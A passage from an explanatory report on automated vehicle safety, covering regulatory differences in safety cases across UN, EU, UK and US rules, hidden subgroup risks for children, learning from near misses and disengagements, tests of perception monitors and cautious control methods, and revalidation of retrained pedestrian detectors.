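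Most American vehicle safety standards predate automated driving. NHTSA has reviewed 81 of them to find out how they apply to automated vehicles, according to its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). NHTSA (2026) has also asked for public comments on the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future American rules. A paper it submitted for an October 2026 UN meeting lists a safety case as a possible chapter, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

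The rules differ in whether they require a safety case and what they ask about different road users:

| Rules | Safety case | Results by type of road user |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | Required | Not among the duties in the published summaries |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Similar content, as a documented safety concept | Tests include pedestrians and cyclists, but manufacturers need not publish miss rates for each |
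| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to regulations and guidance | Not required by the Act itself |
| US federal rules | Not required | Crash reports record who was hit, but not how often the system misses each type |

Comparing automated cars with human drivers only on the total number of people hit can hide worse results for one group. Suppose human drivers would hit 80 adults and 20 children over a given distance, and automated cars would hit 50 adults and 30 children. The automated cars would hit 20 fewer people overall but 50% more children. This could happen with detectors that miss children as often as those Li and colleagues tested. A safety case could report miss rates for children separately, and an assessor could ask for them even where the law does not require them.

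### What manufacturers can learn from cars in use

Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to reveal most shortcuts quickly, as the earlier mileage calculation showed. So manufacturers also record near misses, such as emergency braking or passing very close to a pedestrian. These are more common than crashes, but a car that never detects a pedestrian may not record a near miss with her.

One remedy is to work backwards from late detections. If the car first detects a pedestrian at 12 metres, engineers can check earlier frames to see whether she was already visible at 40 metres. They can then compare how far away the car first detects pedestrians at crossings and elsewhere, for pedestrians of similar size in similar light. Much shorter detection distances elsewhere would suggest that the car relies on the crossing to detect pedestrians. To find pedestrians the car never detects, engineers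 still need another sensor or a random sample of recordings.

A disengagement occurs when the system hands over control or a human takes it. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how cautious the human is and how difficult the roads are. The count can be high because a careful test driver took over ten times without need, or low because an inattentive one did not take over before a crash. Engineers can learn more from individual disengagements by replaying the recording with the background changed and checking whether the detector then finds the object.

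Cars can also raise an alarm when a camera image looks unfamiliar. This works better for detecting heavy fog or a dirty lens than for catching a shortcut, because a shortcut can cause errors on ordinary images, such as a pedestrian in front of a hedge.

### A test of a perception monitor

Salvi and colleagues tested the rule-learning monitor mentioned earlier with a public object detector and street photographs from BDD100K, a large image collection. They trained the monitor on 6,127 images and tested it on 2,626. The monitor received the weather, road type and time of day, along with measures such as brightness and contrast.

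It sorted the training images into ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One consisted of dark city streets at night, the other of certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded these conditions from the car's permitted use, which left 87% of the test images. They then measured whether the monitor could identify the remaining images in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead that the vehicle could hit. They compared it with other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random. The published rates imply these results:

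| Monitor | Hazardous misses it caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 0% | 3% |

Naive Bayes and the decision tree did no better than chance, since a monitor that raises alarms on 40% of images at random will catch about 40% of the misses. The neural network caught most of the misses but would have interrupted the drive on three quarters of the images. The readable rules would rarely have interrupted the drive but caught no hazardous misses.

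Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor had little left to catch because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. The detector still missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the remaining images, but few of these misses were hazardous. The results do not support their abstract's claim that the monitor increased safety more than the others did. However, they do not prove the monitor useless, because the rates imply only about a dozen hazardous misses. A monitor that catches a fifth of such misses would miss all 12 about 7% of the time.

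Another approach is to make the car more cautious when its perception may be wrong. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested this in simulation on systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front. The method estimates the range of real situations that could have produced the network's output, then controls the car as if the riskiest of them were true. It prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average.

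The method needs experts to choose in advance which conditions, such as rain or fog, could affect perception. If they leave out the background, the estimated range may not include the pedestrian the detector missed. Miao and colleagues suspect that the 12 remaining failures occurred because the estimated range did not always include the real situation.

### Checking an update before release

When monitoring reveals a shortcut, the manufacturer may retrain the detector, and the new version needs its own evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and release. For a detector that relied on zebra crossings, revalidation could include:

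1. replaying the recordings in which the old version failed
2. testing new recordings of pedestrians away from crossings, which the developers did not use in retraining
3. repeating the tests for children, night driving and other subgroups, in case the update made one of them worse
4. testing for other background cues that the new version may have learned

Replaying recordings of old failures is the easiest step but gives the weakest evidence, because the developers may have retrained the detector on them. They can apply the zero-failure rule only to new recordings.

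Under the European approval system, a manufacturer has to check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval and may need the authority's agreement before releasing it. In the United States, the manufacturer can usually send the update to every car without prior federal approval. If the new version relies on a different shortcut, NHTSA may first learn of it from crash reports.
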